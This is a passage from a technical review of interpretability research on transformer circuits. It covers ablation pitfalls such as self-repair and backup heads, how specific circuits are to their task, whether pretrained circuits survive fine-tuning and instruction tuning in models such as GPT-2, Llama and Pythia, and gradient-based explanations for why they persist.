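With both heads active, $a=b=1$ and $y=3$. Ablating either head alone leaves $y$ at 3, because the other still supplies the name. Ablating both reduces $y$ to 0. A researcher who tests one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they produce the entire effect.

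Now suppose that B is a backup that is inactive unless A is missing, so that $b = 1-a$. Ablating A, B or both gives the same three results as before, but in the intact model A now performs the whole function alone. Ablation results alone cannot distinguish the two cases, but measuring B's activity in the intact model can.

When the name mover heads in GPT-2 small are ablated, backup name movers compensate for them. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. To measure it, they can compare a head's direct contribution to the logit difference with how much the total logit difference falls when that head is ablated. If a head contributes 2 and the total falls by only 0.5, other components have made up 1.5.

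Self-repair makes it hard to compare checkpoints by ablation alone. Suppose ablating a head lowers task performance by 2 points in the base model and by 0.5 in the fine-tuned one. The head may now contribute less, or it may contribute as much as before while later heads compensate more for its removal. To tell which, researchers need to measure the head's direct contribution in both models.

Ablating components together is the obvious remedy, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million subsets. Researchers therefore have to sample combinations or choose them using a hypothesis about which heads might replace each other.

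Ablation can also miss causes that act through a chain. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who notices it, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, an early component in a network may affect a later one that affects the answer, yet ablating the early one may leave the answer unchanged. Mueller expects this to be common because each component usually receives information by many routes and no single earlier component controls it.

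Mueller gives the example of a circuit that continues a numbered list with "4" in Pythia 70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Marks and colleagues had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but their circuit included no features that feed into it. They had selected features by their effect on the final answer. Mueller used the same method but selected features by their effect on the layer 3 feature's activation, and found its inputs. Features in the first layer detect particular numbers, those in the next layer detect sequences of numbers, and those in the layer after that detect increasing sequences.

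Researchers need not include every local influence. Mueller's search also returned features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the texts he used more than how the model counts. He suggests that components with a direct effect on the output may be enough for pruning or editing a model, but that predicting how it will generalise requires at least some of the earlier steps. Fine-tuning could change those earlier steps without changing which components affect the answer on the researcher's prompts. A circuit selected only by effects on the answer could miss that change.

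### Circuits that are not specific to their task

A circuit might pass every test described so far and still explain little about its task, because the same components might be necessary for everything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models with between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard sets of school science questions.

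For each task, a separate circuit was extracted for each of 1,000 prompts. Each circuit consisted of the 10% of attention heads and whole MLP blocks with the highest EAP-IG scores. The task's shared circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits. Across models and tasks, the shared circuit covered a median of 90.7% of each prompt's circuit, so the method found largely the same components from prompt to prompt.

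To test whether the models needed them, Li and Subramani set the shared circuit's outputs to zero. Removing that much of a model does some damage whatever the components do, so they also removed a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. They define

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

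Necessity was clearly positive for addition, the colour questions and both sets of science questions, but low for Boolean logic and indirect objects. Every intact model answered all the indirect-object prompts correctly, so poor performance cannot explain the low score on that task. A method can therefore return the same components repeatedly even when removing them hurts performance little more than removing other components.

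Li and Subramani then removed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on the other tasks. If circuits are specific, accuracy on a task should fall most when its own circuit is removed. On average, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The addition circuit shared roughly half its components with each of the other five. When two circuits were compared, removing the components that appeared in only one of them was generally no more damaging than removing a random set, with addition the only exception.

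Circuits made of individual MLP neurons, by contrast, were specific to their task but inconsistent across its prompts. Removing a task's own neurons lowered performance on that task by 22.1 points more than removing another task's neurons did, but the shared circuit covered a median of only 2.5% of each prompt's circuit. Li and Subramani also tried features from sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 2B, which were about as specific as neurons and more consistent on five of the six tasks, though still far less consistent than heads and MLP blocks.

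Some of the overlap follows from the size of the units. Of the 234 heads and MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B, only 26 are MLP blocks. A circuit made of the top 10% of components contains about 24, and EAP-IG selected mostly MLP blocks. Any two sets of 22 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 18, whatever the tasks. But this cannot explain all of the overlap, because in the Llama and Qwen models, where attention heads made up most of each circuit, two tasks' circuits still shared 45–49% of their combined components.

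A more favourable reading is that models reuse general operations, which helps them generalise. Merullo and colleagues argued for this in 2024, after finding that the circuits for indirect objects and for naming an object's colour shared 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 medium. Both tasks involve copying a word from the context. Li and Subramani found comparable overlap between addition and science questions, which have no obvious procedure in common, but they accept that reuse may be real and worth studying. A head that copies words in many tasks has a definite function, but appearing in the circuit for addition does not make it an "addition head".

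### One circuit measured across training

Li and Subramani also followed circuits through the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B, whose intermediate checkpoints are public. The main stage of pretraining covered about 4 trillion tokens. They then examined two versions of the model trained on about 51 billion more tokens of curated data, with a falling learning rate. This final phase is still pretraining, but it resembles fine-tuning because it continues from existing weights with a different mix of data.

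This analysis used stricter shared circuits, whose components had to appear for at least 95% of prompts. With circuits drawn from the top 10% of components, consistency was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, when the shared circuits covered 44–67% of each prompt's circuit. Accuracy on most tasks was still near chance then, so the consistent components were not yet solving those tasks.

The most striking result came from the indirect-object task. With the circuit drawn from the top 30% of components, its necessity was 50–70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage, but fell to 9–13% after the final phase. The model may have largely stopped relying on the circuit, but the score can also fall for other reasons.

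A circuit's measured necessity can fall even when removing the circuit does as much damage as before, because the components outside it have become more important. Suppose the intact model's accuracy is 80% at two checkpoints, and removing the circuit reduces it to 8% at both. If removing the random set reduces accuracy to 56% at the first checkpoint, necessity is (56 − 8)/80, or 60%. If it reduces accuracy to 16% at the second, necessity is (16 − 8)/80, or 10%. This is a realistic concern for OLMo-2-1B, which has just 272 components. On the colour questions after the final phase, removing random components cut accuracy from 93–98% to 38–63%.

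Li and Subramani also extracted a new circuit at each checkpoint, so the two scores may describe different sets of components. Necessity is a fraction of the accuracy on indirect objects, which also changed considerably during training. Li and Subramani describe necessity as hard to interpret across most of pretraining, mainly because accuracy on the other tasks was so low. The drop is good evidence that the task's mechanism or its surroundings changed in the final phase, but it does not establish that the model stopped using the old circuit.

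### The choice of method, metric and ablation

Researchers can get different circuits from the same checkpoint by changing the method. Li and Subramani repeated their analysis with relevance patching (RelP), which resembles EAP-IG but uses different rules to pass credit backwards through the network. In Gemma 2 2B, MLP blocks made up 95% of the indirect-object circuit from EAP-IG, while attention heads made up 81% of the one from RelP. The two methods' scores agreed best in the Llama models, but even there the circuits had an overlap of only 0.15 to 0.45.

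The broader pattern held up better. With RelP, circuits of heads and MLP blocks were still much more consistent than circuits of neurons (61.1% versus 3.7%) and much less specific (a gap of 6.2 points versus 22). A general finding about a type of circuit may therefore be more reliable than the list of components in any one circuit of that type.

The choice of ablation can also create an apparent change between models. Suppose a head outputs 4 on every prompt and adds 1 when a name occurs twice, which happens in half the prompts. Its average output is 4.5. Mean ablation replaces the output with this average, which shifts it by 0.5 in either direction and removes only the information about repetition. Zero ablation also removes the constant 4. If fine-tuning raises the constant to 8, zero ablation will cause a larger change than before, and the head may seem more important although it carries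 the same information. Mean ablation would show no difference if researchers recompute the average for the fine-tuned model. Reusing the base model's average of 4.5 would introduce a new error.

In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed that standard measures of circuit quality can be fragile, and Shi and colleagues proposed formal statistical tests for necessity, sufficiency and minimality, as Li and Subramani note. These tests help researchers judge whether a result could be due to chance, but researchers still have to choose which metric and ablation to use.

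### What a comparison of two models has to report

Before claiming that a component has the same function in a base model and its fine-tuned version, researchers need to use the same prompts, contrast, metric, ablation, units and discovery method in both. They should also say whether they are claiming that the parts, the computation or the use persists.

An overlap score has to be compared with a baseline. Suppose the addition circuits of the base and fine-tuned models have an overlap of 0.6. If two addition circuits found in the base model using separate samples of prompts have an overlap of 0.65, fine-tuning may have changed very little, but if their overlap is 0.95, it probably changed something. If the base model's addition circuit also has an overlap of 0.55 with its circuit for science questions, 0.6 is weak evidence that anything specific to addition has survived.

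For ablations, researchers should separately report the accuracy of the intact model, the model without the circuit, and the model without a matched random set of components, because a single ratio doesn't show which accuracy changed. They should also test likely backups together with the main components, and report each component's direct contribution alongside the effect of removing it. They should run the base model's circuit in the fine-tuned model and vice versa, since two searches can return different circuits even when both circuits work in both models.

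## Does the same circuit still do the work after fine-tuning?

One way to test whether a circuit survives fine-tuning is to locate it in the base model, ablate everything else in the fine-tuned model, and check whether that model can still do the task. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* for a task that models performed better after training on arithmetic. They concluded that fine-tuning strengthens a mechanism the base model already has. Later studies offer some evidence of how far this holds for other tasks and models.

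### Objects in boxes

The model reads a list covering seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and must then complete "Box F contains the". The labels are random letters, and nothing moves between boxes. Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. Prakash and colleagues named each object before its box in the list but after it in the question, so the model can't solve the task by finding an earlier copy of the question and repeating the word that followed.

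They compared four 7-billion-parameter models. Llama-7B is the base model. Other developers had fine-tuned it on user-shared conversations to make Vicuna-7B, and on computer-generated arithmetic with LoRA to make Goat-7B. Prakash and colleagues added FLoat-7B, trained on the same arithmetic data without LoRA so that all of its weights could change. The arithmetic data had nothing to do with boxes, yet both arithmetic models scored 0.82 on the task, compared with 0.66 for Llama.

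Prakash and colleagues used path patching on 300 prompts, working backwards from Llama's answer, and found four groups of attention heads. Five heads act at the "F" in the list, where they mostly attend to other words in the same clause. Twenty heads act at the "F" in the question and detect where in the list that box appeared. Seven heads carry this position to the last word of the prompt. There, forty heads use the position in their queries to find "apple" and copy that word into the answer. The groups add up to 72, but some heads belong to more than one group, so there are 67 different heads. The researchers left all the MLP layers in place because they wanted to know how information moves between words rather than how the model transforms it.

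They then mean-ablated every head outside the circuit in all four models and measured accuracy on 500 prompts. They later did the same with a circuit they had found in Goat.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model | Llama's circuit alone | Goat's circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
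| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Llama's circuit reproduces 97% of Vicuna's accuracy and 88–89% of the accuracy of the arithmetic models. In Goat, the circuit alone has an accuracy of 0.73, 7 points higher than in Llama. The full model improved by 16 points, so the inherited circuit improved, but something outside it contributed too.

For comparison, Prakash and colleagues tested random circuits with the same number of heads at each position. These scored 0.00 to 0.01, far below the 0.14 expected from guessing, so their outputs mostly weren't objects from the list. Almost any working set of heads would score higher. A harder comparison would use heads that are necessary for some other task in Llama.

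These results are good evidence that the parts persisted. They show that the inherited heads are sufficient for most of the performance, but not that the fine-tuned models would fail without them, which must be true if the models still use them.

### What the heads carry

The same heads could still do different jobs in different models. To identify their jobs, Prakash and colleagues used desiderata-based component masking (DCM), which Davies and colleagues introduced in 2023. DCM replaces the heads' outputs with their outputs from a second text, chosen so that each hypothesis about the heads predicts a different answer.

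Suppose the model reads that the document is in Box X, the pot is in Box Y and the cross is in Box Z, and must say what Box X contains. The right answer is "document". In the second text, a book is in Box A, a cup is in Box B and a computer is in Box C, and the model must say what a different box contains in each test.

| What the patched heads might carry | Box in the second question | Predicted answer |
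|---|---|---|
| The object itself | Box B | "cup", which is not in the original text |
| The box's label | Box Y | "pot", because the original text puts it in Box Y |
| The position in the list | Box C, the third box | "cross", the third object in the original text |

A single head may not change the answer by itself, and there are too many combinations to try. DCM therefore learns which heads to patch together. It gives each head $h$ a mask value $W_h$, which is 1 if the head keeps its own output and 0 if it receives the output from the second text, and uses gradient descent to minimise

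$$\mathcal{L} = -\text{logit}_{\text{target}} + \lambda\sum_h (1-W_h),$$

with $\lambda = 0.01$. The first term rewards a high score for the predicted answer, and the second adds a small cost for each patched head. Prakash and colleagues trained the masks on 1,000 examples and tested the selected heads on new ones.

In Llama, all 40 heads that attend to the object carry the object itself, so they are called value fetchers. In the group before them, the position transmitters, five of the seven heads carry position. So do 14 of the 20 heads in the group before that, the position detectors. It was surprising that these heads carry position, because the box's label would have been the obvious thing to pass along.

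Prakash and colleagues speculate that the model tracks position by counting pairs of boxes and objects. It doesn't seem to count words. When they added an introductory phrase to the second text, patching the position transmitters gave the predicted answer 35% of the time. This fell to 25% with an extra box and object at the start of the list, and to 20% with a mention of three other boxes. None of their eleven variants exceeded 38%, so these heads influence the choice of object but do not determine it alone.

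Prakash and colleagues repeated the main tests on the same heads in the fine-tuned models, and each group that responded carried the same kind of information as before. The position heads did about as well in Vicuna and Goat as in Llama, and better in FLoat. The value fetchers improved in all three, by as much as 20% in Goat. The five heads at the start of the circuit did not respond to any of the tests in any model. They are called structure readers because of what they attend to, but nobody knows what they compute or whether it stayed the same after fine-tuning.

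### Patching from one model into another

To find where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching (CMAP). Ordinary activation patching compares two inputs in one model, whereas CMAP compares two models on one input (*Weight Patching*, 2026). The researcher runs Goat on a box prompt and saves the outputs of a chosen group of heads, then runs Llama on the same prompt, replacing those heads' outputs with Goat's. The rest of Llama computes the answer as usual. If accuracy rises from 0.66 towards 0.82, the patched outputs contain some of what made Goat better.

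Patching the value fetchers alone raised Llama to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned models. Patching the position transmitters also helped considerably, but less. Patching could have failed, because fine-tuning might have changed how the heads encode information so much that Llama's later layers could no longer use it.

The heads kept the same role after fine-tuning, but their outputs changed. If the heads in Goat and Llama had produced the same outputs on the same prompt, swapping those outputs would have made no difference.

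It is less clear that the value fetchers themselves improved. They come at the end of the circuit, so the outputs saved from Goat already reflect everything that Goat's earlier layers did. If fine-tuning had improved only the position detectors, Goat's value fetchers would still attend to the right object more often, and patching their outputs into Llama would still raise its accuracy. The same problem arises in Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" example, where restoring a late neuron also restores the effect of the head before it. The gain from patching the position transmitters suggests that at least part of the improvement arises earlier in the circuit.

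Combining two models can also produce behaviour that neither has. *Represented but misread* (2026) patched internal states between base models and their supervised fine-tuned versions. In one pair, states from layer 12 of the fine-tuned model lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model scored −0.04. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for this by transferring states between two checkpoints on the same addition problem, then on a problem with the opposite carry, and counting only the difference between the results. Prakash and colleagues had no such control, but disruption from mixing models would more likely lower accuracy than raise it to exactly the fine-tuned model's level.

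### What the larger circuits leave open

Prakash and colleagues also searched for new circuits in Goat and FLoat and found 175 heads in each, compared with 72 in Llama. They infer that fine-tuning added components to the mechanism. But path patching only ranks heads, and the researcher decides how many to keep. Prakash and colleagues started with 90 heads in Llama and 200 each in Goat and FLoat, then removed those that contributed less than 1%. This left 80% of the starting heads in Llama and 87.5% in the other two models. A search that started with 200 heads in Llama might also have ended with far more than 72.

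The last column of the table above gives another reason for doubt. Goat's circuit scores 0.77 in Llama, better than the full Llama model, even though Llama has had no training in arithmetic. The extra heads therefore seem to help in the base model already, or at least do no harm. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of Llama's other heads work against the right answer, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small, and that the ablation removes their influence. If so, fine-tuning may have helped partly by making such heads less disruptive. The evidence is not very strong, since FLoat's circuit scores only 0.69 in Llama.

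"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms" describes the larger circuits in Goat and FLoat as approximately supersets of Llama's. When heads are compared within each functional group, 54 of the 72 heads in Llama's circuit also appear in Goat's, and 54 appear in FLoat's. The missing quarter consists mostly of value fetchers in both cases. This does not show that the missing heads lost their function, because the selection methods and thresholds affect which heads appear.

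The ablation results are the closest to a direct test of whether the models use these heads. Prakash and colleagues removed each group of heads from the otherwise intact model. Removing the position detectors reduced accuracy to 0.04 in Llama, 0.06 in Goat and 0.19 in FLoat, so all three models depend on that step. Removing the value fetchers reduced Llama to 0.19, but Goat still scored 0.41 and FLoat 0.51, even though more heads were removed from each (68, compared with 40 in Llama). Goat and FLoat must have other ways of retrieving the object, perhaps through backup heads. The removed groups also include heads from outside Llama's circuit, so the results don't measure how much the fine-tuned models need the heads they inherited from it.

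### Training on the task itself

Fine-tuning on arithmetic improved entity tracking only as a side effect. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small directly on indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. They trained it on 6,360 sentences for 1 to 100 passes and searched for the circuit again at several points during training.

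The average logit difference rose from 3.55 before fine-tuning to 11.56 after three passes and 26.83 after a hundred. GPT-2 small already preferred the right name almost every time, so most of the increase is added confidence in answers it already got right. At every stage, the researchers found a circuit that reproduced at least 98% of the full model's logit difference, with the same types of heads as the published circuit and no new mechanism. They call this circuit amplification.

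Fine-tuning changed the circuit in three ways. First, existing heads performed their original functions more strongly. For example, head 9.9, a name mover, attended less to the repeated name and contributed more to the correct one. Second, new heads joined the circuit in roles that other heads already had. Third, some backup name movers became regular name movers. One of these, head 10.10, increased its direct contribution to the logit difference from 0.4 to 1.8 after three passes.

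Chhabra and colleagues also ran the original circuit in the fine-tuned models, which shows how much the new heads matter. After three passes, the scores of the new and original circuits differed by 2.2, or 19% of the new circuit's score. After a hundred passes, the difference was 0.41, or less than 2%, although the new circuit had grown by then. The new heads made a difference early in training, but with longer training the inherited heads could account for nearly all of the new circuit's score.

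To help locate the change within each head, Chhabra and colleagues used a variant of CMAP. They transferred only the attention patterns from the fine-tuned model to the original one, leaving the original value and output matrices in place. Each head in the original circuit then performed its function better. Some of the amplification therefore comes from changes in which tokens the heads attend to, not just from how strongly they write to the residual stream.

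The negative name movers also became stronger, even after long training, although they lower the score of the right answer. Fine-tuning can therefore strengthen heads that don't directly help with the task. Chhabra and colleagues suggest that these heads contribute to self-repair, which grew during training when measured on head 9.9, but did not establish that this is why the heads survived.

In this experiment, the circuit's parts and their roles persisted, but the strength of their outputs changed. The experiment also gives better evidence than the entity-tracking study about whether the fine-tuned model uses the original circuit. When Chhabra and colleagues ablated groups of heads from that circuit, the logit difference changed much more in the fine-tuned model than in the original. Some of that is expected because the fine-tuned model had a larger logit difference before ablation, but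 the result does show that it still relied on those heads for the task.

Amplification depends on the training data. The logit difference on the same task was 5.39 in a version of GPT-2 that other developers had fine-tuned on instructions, 4.5 in one fine-tuned on mathematical papers, and 3.46, slightly below the original, in one fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Chhabra and colleagues also tested sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. After three training passes on this task, one of the important heads attended to the same place and wrote the same kind of information, but about twice as strongly.

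Training on wrong answers, by contrast, preserved the circuit's components but changed what they computed. When the training sentences ended with the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark", the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06 after five passes. Head 9.9 was still important, but it now raised the score of the repeated name and lowered the score of the other name. The negative name movers also reversed direction. Retraining on correct sentences restored the original roles.

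### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

GPT-2 small and Llama-7B are old models, and today's assistants go through far more post-training than these experiments involved. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with their instruction-tuned versions. They studied anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it. One prompt mentions either 15 or 49 in a sentence about a slot machine, before a question whose right answer is 27 days. The model chooses from nine possible answers. In the control prompt, a string of X's replaces the number.

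They measured the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the answer that matches the anchor. The anchor lowered this difference in all four models, with a larger drop in the instruction-tuned versions. They then used EAP-IG to rank the connections that carry the effect, and compared the top 5% in each pair of models.

The base and instruction-tuned versions shared 64–66% of these connections, an overlap of 0.47–0.49 as a share of all the connections in either circuit. Instruction tuning therefore changed the list of connections little more than a change of prompt does within one model. When Owusu and colleagues compared the circuits for low and high anchors in a single model, the overlap was only 0.49–0.55. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) similarly compared variants of the same task in a single model and found average overlaps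 between 0.30 and 0.66.

Owusu and colleagues tested whether circuits from each version of the model worked in the other. They ran each circuit on the control prompt and replaced all other activations with those from the anchored prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit restored the whole difference between the two prompts. Averaged over circuits of all sizes, faithfulness was 0.90–0.99 for circuits from the other version and 0.92–0.97 for the model's own.

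That average is a poor measure of small circuits, however, because circuits with more than a tenth of all connections make up nine tenths of the range. A ranking that restored nothing until it included every connection would still score 0.25 from the last step alone, and random rankings scored between 0.25 and 0.33. Circuits with 5% of the connections are a harder test.

| Model tested | Anchor | Its own circuit | Same model, other anchor | Other version, same anchor |
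|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base | Low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen instruct | Low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Llama base | Low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama instruct | Low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Qwen base | High | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen instruct | High | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama base | High | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama instruct | High | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Owusu and colleagues conclude that small circuits transfer less reliably between base and instruction-tuned models than between anchors. The clearest case is Qwen's base model with a low anchor, where faithfulness falls from 0.92 to 0.29. But transfer within one model is also erratic. On average, using the other anchor's circuit changed faithfulness by 0.27, and using the other version's circuit changed it by 0.36. With eight comparisons, this is weak evidence that instruction tuning has an effect beyond the ordinary instability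 of small circuits.

The anchoring results therefore suggest that a circuit's parts persist, in the sense that many of the same connections rank highly in both versions of the model. A circuit found in one version is also often sufficient in the other, though the results don't show that either version needs it. They don't test whether the computation persists, because the researchers did not work out what any of the heads do.

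*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) examined the roles of attention heads in prompts that contradict what a model learned in pretraining. It found that instruction tuning kept the same heads in the later layers, with the same roles and largely the same connections, but changed how much weight they had. Although the heads kept their roles, the tuned models behaved differently and were less likely to accept a short, unsupported false statement. They still accepted a coherent false passage.

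The results differ for single neurons. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) found that base and instruction-tuned models shared only 8–29% of the 200 neurons it selected for each task. But Li and Subramani's neuron circuits barely overlapped even between prompts for the same task in the same model, so low overlap alone does not show that fine-tuning replaced the neurons.

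Base models can already do all of these tasks to some extent. The connections in the circuit may change more when fine-tuning teaches something that the base model does badly. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) examined this possibility with arithmetic.

### The same algorithm in different heads

All these comparisons are between a model before fine-tuning and the same model after it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) instead follows circuits through pretraining in the Pythia models, whose developers saved 154 checkpoints over 300 billion tokens. The paper does not cover fine-tuning, but it shows what can happen to a circuit as training continues.

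In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens, then suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, and other heads took over. Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Near the end of training, head 5.9 stopped being the main successor head, and head 11.0 took on more of that role at the same time. Performance on the tasks barely changed.

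Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the model still solved the indirect-object task in the same way. The finished model's circuit has the same main steps as GPT-2 small's, but in the final step copy suppression heads help the name movers by lowering the score of the wrong name. For each step, the researchers ablated the heads that had the relevant role at the time and divided the effect by the effect of ablating every component that could have influenced that step. These shares would have dropped if the model had switched to another method.

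The scores for the circuit's steps stayed fairly stable from the time the circuit formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The final step stayed above 70%, and the others were generally above 50%, so other components may also contribute. The circuit differed slightly between models. For example, the 160-million-parameter model's circuit has no duplicate token heads. The task is also simple, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

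Head 4.6 fails all three tests of persistence as a name mover. It is no longer important in that role, it no longer computes the same thing, and the model does not rely on it to copy names. The algorithm, meaning the arrangement of roles, persists, but different heads fill those roles. A researcher who checked only the heads from an early checkpoint could wrongly conclude that the mechanism had disappeared. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to search the fine-tuned model for other heads with the same roles, as Prakash and colleagues and Chhabra and colleagues did.

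Such changes may be less common in larger models, where circuits generally kept more of the same components from one checkpoint to the next. But on a task about choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, Tigges and colleagues still saw substantial changes late in training. Fine-tuning usually involves much less text than pretraining. Head 4.6 kept its role for some 26 billion tokens before losing it, while even a hundred passes through Chhabra and colleagues' sentences would total only about 13 million tokens, assuming 20 tokens per sentence.

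## Why does fine-tuning leave pretrained circuits in place?

An ordinary fine-tuning loss has no term that rewards keeping a pretrained circuit, and usually none that rewards removing one. Researchers have offered several explanations for why so many circuits survive. Circuits that the fine-tuning data do not involve may get almost no gradient, and little else changes them. The changes to the weights may be too small or too narrow to disturb the circuits. Many tasks may depend on the same parts, so changing those parts would harm performance on all of them. Reinforcement learning may also keep the model's outputs close to those of the base model.

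Researchers have changed how models are trained to test all of these explanations except the sharing of parts. Most of these experiments used small models and measured answers or internal representations, so they provide only indirect evidence about whole circuits.

### Errors and silent circuits

The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight $w$ is the rate at which the loss changes as $w$ changes. For a single next-token prediction, it is

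$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}=\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial w},$$

where $z_k$ is the model's score for token $k$, $p_k$ is its probability, and $y_k$ is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others. The first factor is the error in the output, and the second is the weight's effect on the output.

Suppose raising a weight by one unit raises the right token's score by 0.5 and changes no other score. If the model already gives the right token a probability of 0.99, the size of the error is 0.01 and the size of the gradient is 0.005. At a probability of 0.2, the error is 0.8 and the gradient is 0.4, which is 80 times larger. A circuit that already gets its task right therefore receives a small gradient. The gradient is not zero, though, and Chhabra and colleagues' training on indirect objects kept strengthening a circuit that had almost always chosen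 the right name.

Errors on individual predictions can also average to zero. If "the" follows some phrase half the time and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the prediction is 0.5 too low when "the" appears and 0.5 too high when it doesn't. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee et al., 2026) derives the general result for a simplified linear model that has learned the pretraining distribution. The first fine-tuning step is proportional to $p_{\text{ft}}(y\mid x)-p_{\text{pre}}(y\mid x)$, the difference between the probabilities of token $y$ after context $x$ in the fine-tuning and pretraining data. If both datasets follow the same grammar, fine-tuning in this model doesn't update a grammar circuit in a consistent direction, even if the circuit is often active.

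The second factor protects circuits that are inactive on the fine-tuning data. For a layer that computes $y=Wx$, *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) writes the gradient of the weight $W_{ij}$ as $g_i x_j$, the gradient at the layer's output $i$ times the activation at its input $j$. If a neuron is active only on French text, its activation is zero on English text, so English text gives no gradient to the weights that carry its output. If the neuron's activation function is flat below zero, the weights leading into it get no gradient either. An attention head always outputs something, because its attention weights sum to one, but it gets no gradient if small changes to its output don't change the loss.

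Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, showed that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a learned shortcut in place. They trained image classifiers on photographs of ten kinds of object, some with a small added box whose position identified the object. They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 images without boxes. The table shows the percentage accuracy of networks originally trained with boxes in 60% of their images. For the last column, the researchers kept the box but replaced the picture behind it, so a high score means that the network still uses the box to classify the image.

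| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in the right place | Box in a random place | Right box, different picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks still used the shortcut when a box appeared in the image. Testing only on clean images would have missed this, and the fine-tuning would have seemed to work. This fits the gradient argument, since weights that respond only to boxes have no effect on images without them.

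Lubana and colleagues' own explanation is geometric. After fine-tuning at a small or medium learning rate, they could usually move in a straight line from the old weights to the new ones without the loss rising. They conjecture that two networks without such a path between them must rely on different mechanisms. Their remedy, connectivity-based fine-tuning, pushes the weights to a point where the loss does rise along the straight line from the old weights. It also trains on images with boxes and penalises differences between the network's average representations of images with and without them. The box detector is active during this training, so it receives a gradient. But because the method makes both changes at once, it is not a clean test of the gradient argument.

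Ordinary fine-tuning did remove the shortcut in two cases. In the first, the learning rate was large, which Lubana and colleagues expect to distort useful features as well. In the second, the network had seen a box in every training image and had learned nothing usable about the objects themselves, so it had to form a new mechanism.

### What Adam changes

In practice, the 80-fold difference between the two gradients above has little effect on step size, because developers usually train with Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so each step is roughly the learning rate $\eta$, whether the gradient is 0.005 or 0.4. A gradient of exactly zero still produces no step, so the argument about silent neurons still holds, but the argument about small errors needs revising.

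Under Adam, a weight moves much farther when its successive gradients agree in sign. If they agree, the weight moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the signs are random, the steps partly cancel and the weight typically ends up about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ from where it began. With $\eta = 2\times10^{-5}$ and 5,000 steps, these distances are 0.1 and 0.0014.

This may be why Wang (2026) found little relation between gradient size and weight change in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*. Wang measured the gradient in each layer of the base model Gemma-2-2B and compared it with how much that layer's weights had changed in the instruction-tuned version. The correlation was −0.12, but it should be clearly positive if the simple argument is right. Because the real fine-tuning data are not public, Wang had to compute the gradients on 12 general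 snippets of text, and gradients on the real data could differ.

*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) tracked individual parameters in LoRA's matrix $B$. In supervised fine-tuning, parameters singled out by a circuit search moved about half to two-thirds as far as randomly chosen ones (0.24–0.41 times the mean squared movement). Under GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt, updates concentrated on the singled-out parameters, where the gradients kept a consistent direction. A circuit's importance therefore doesn't always protect it from change.

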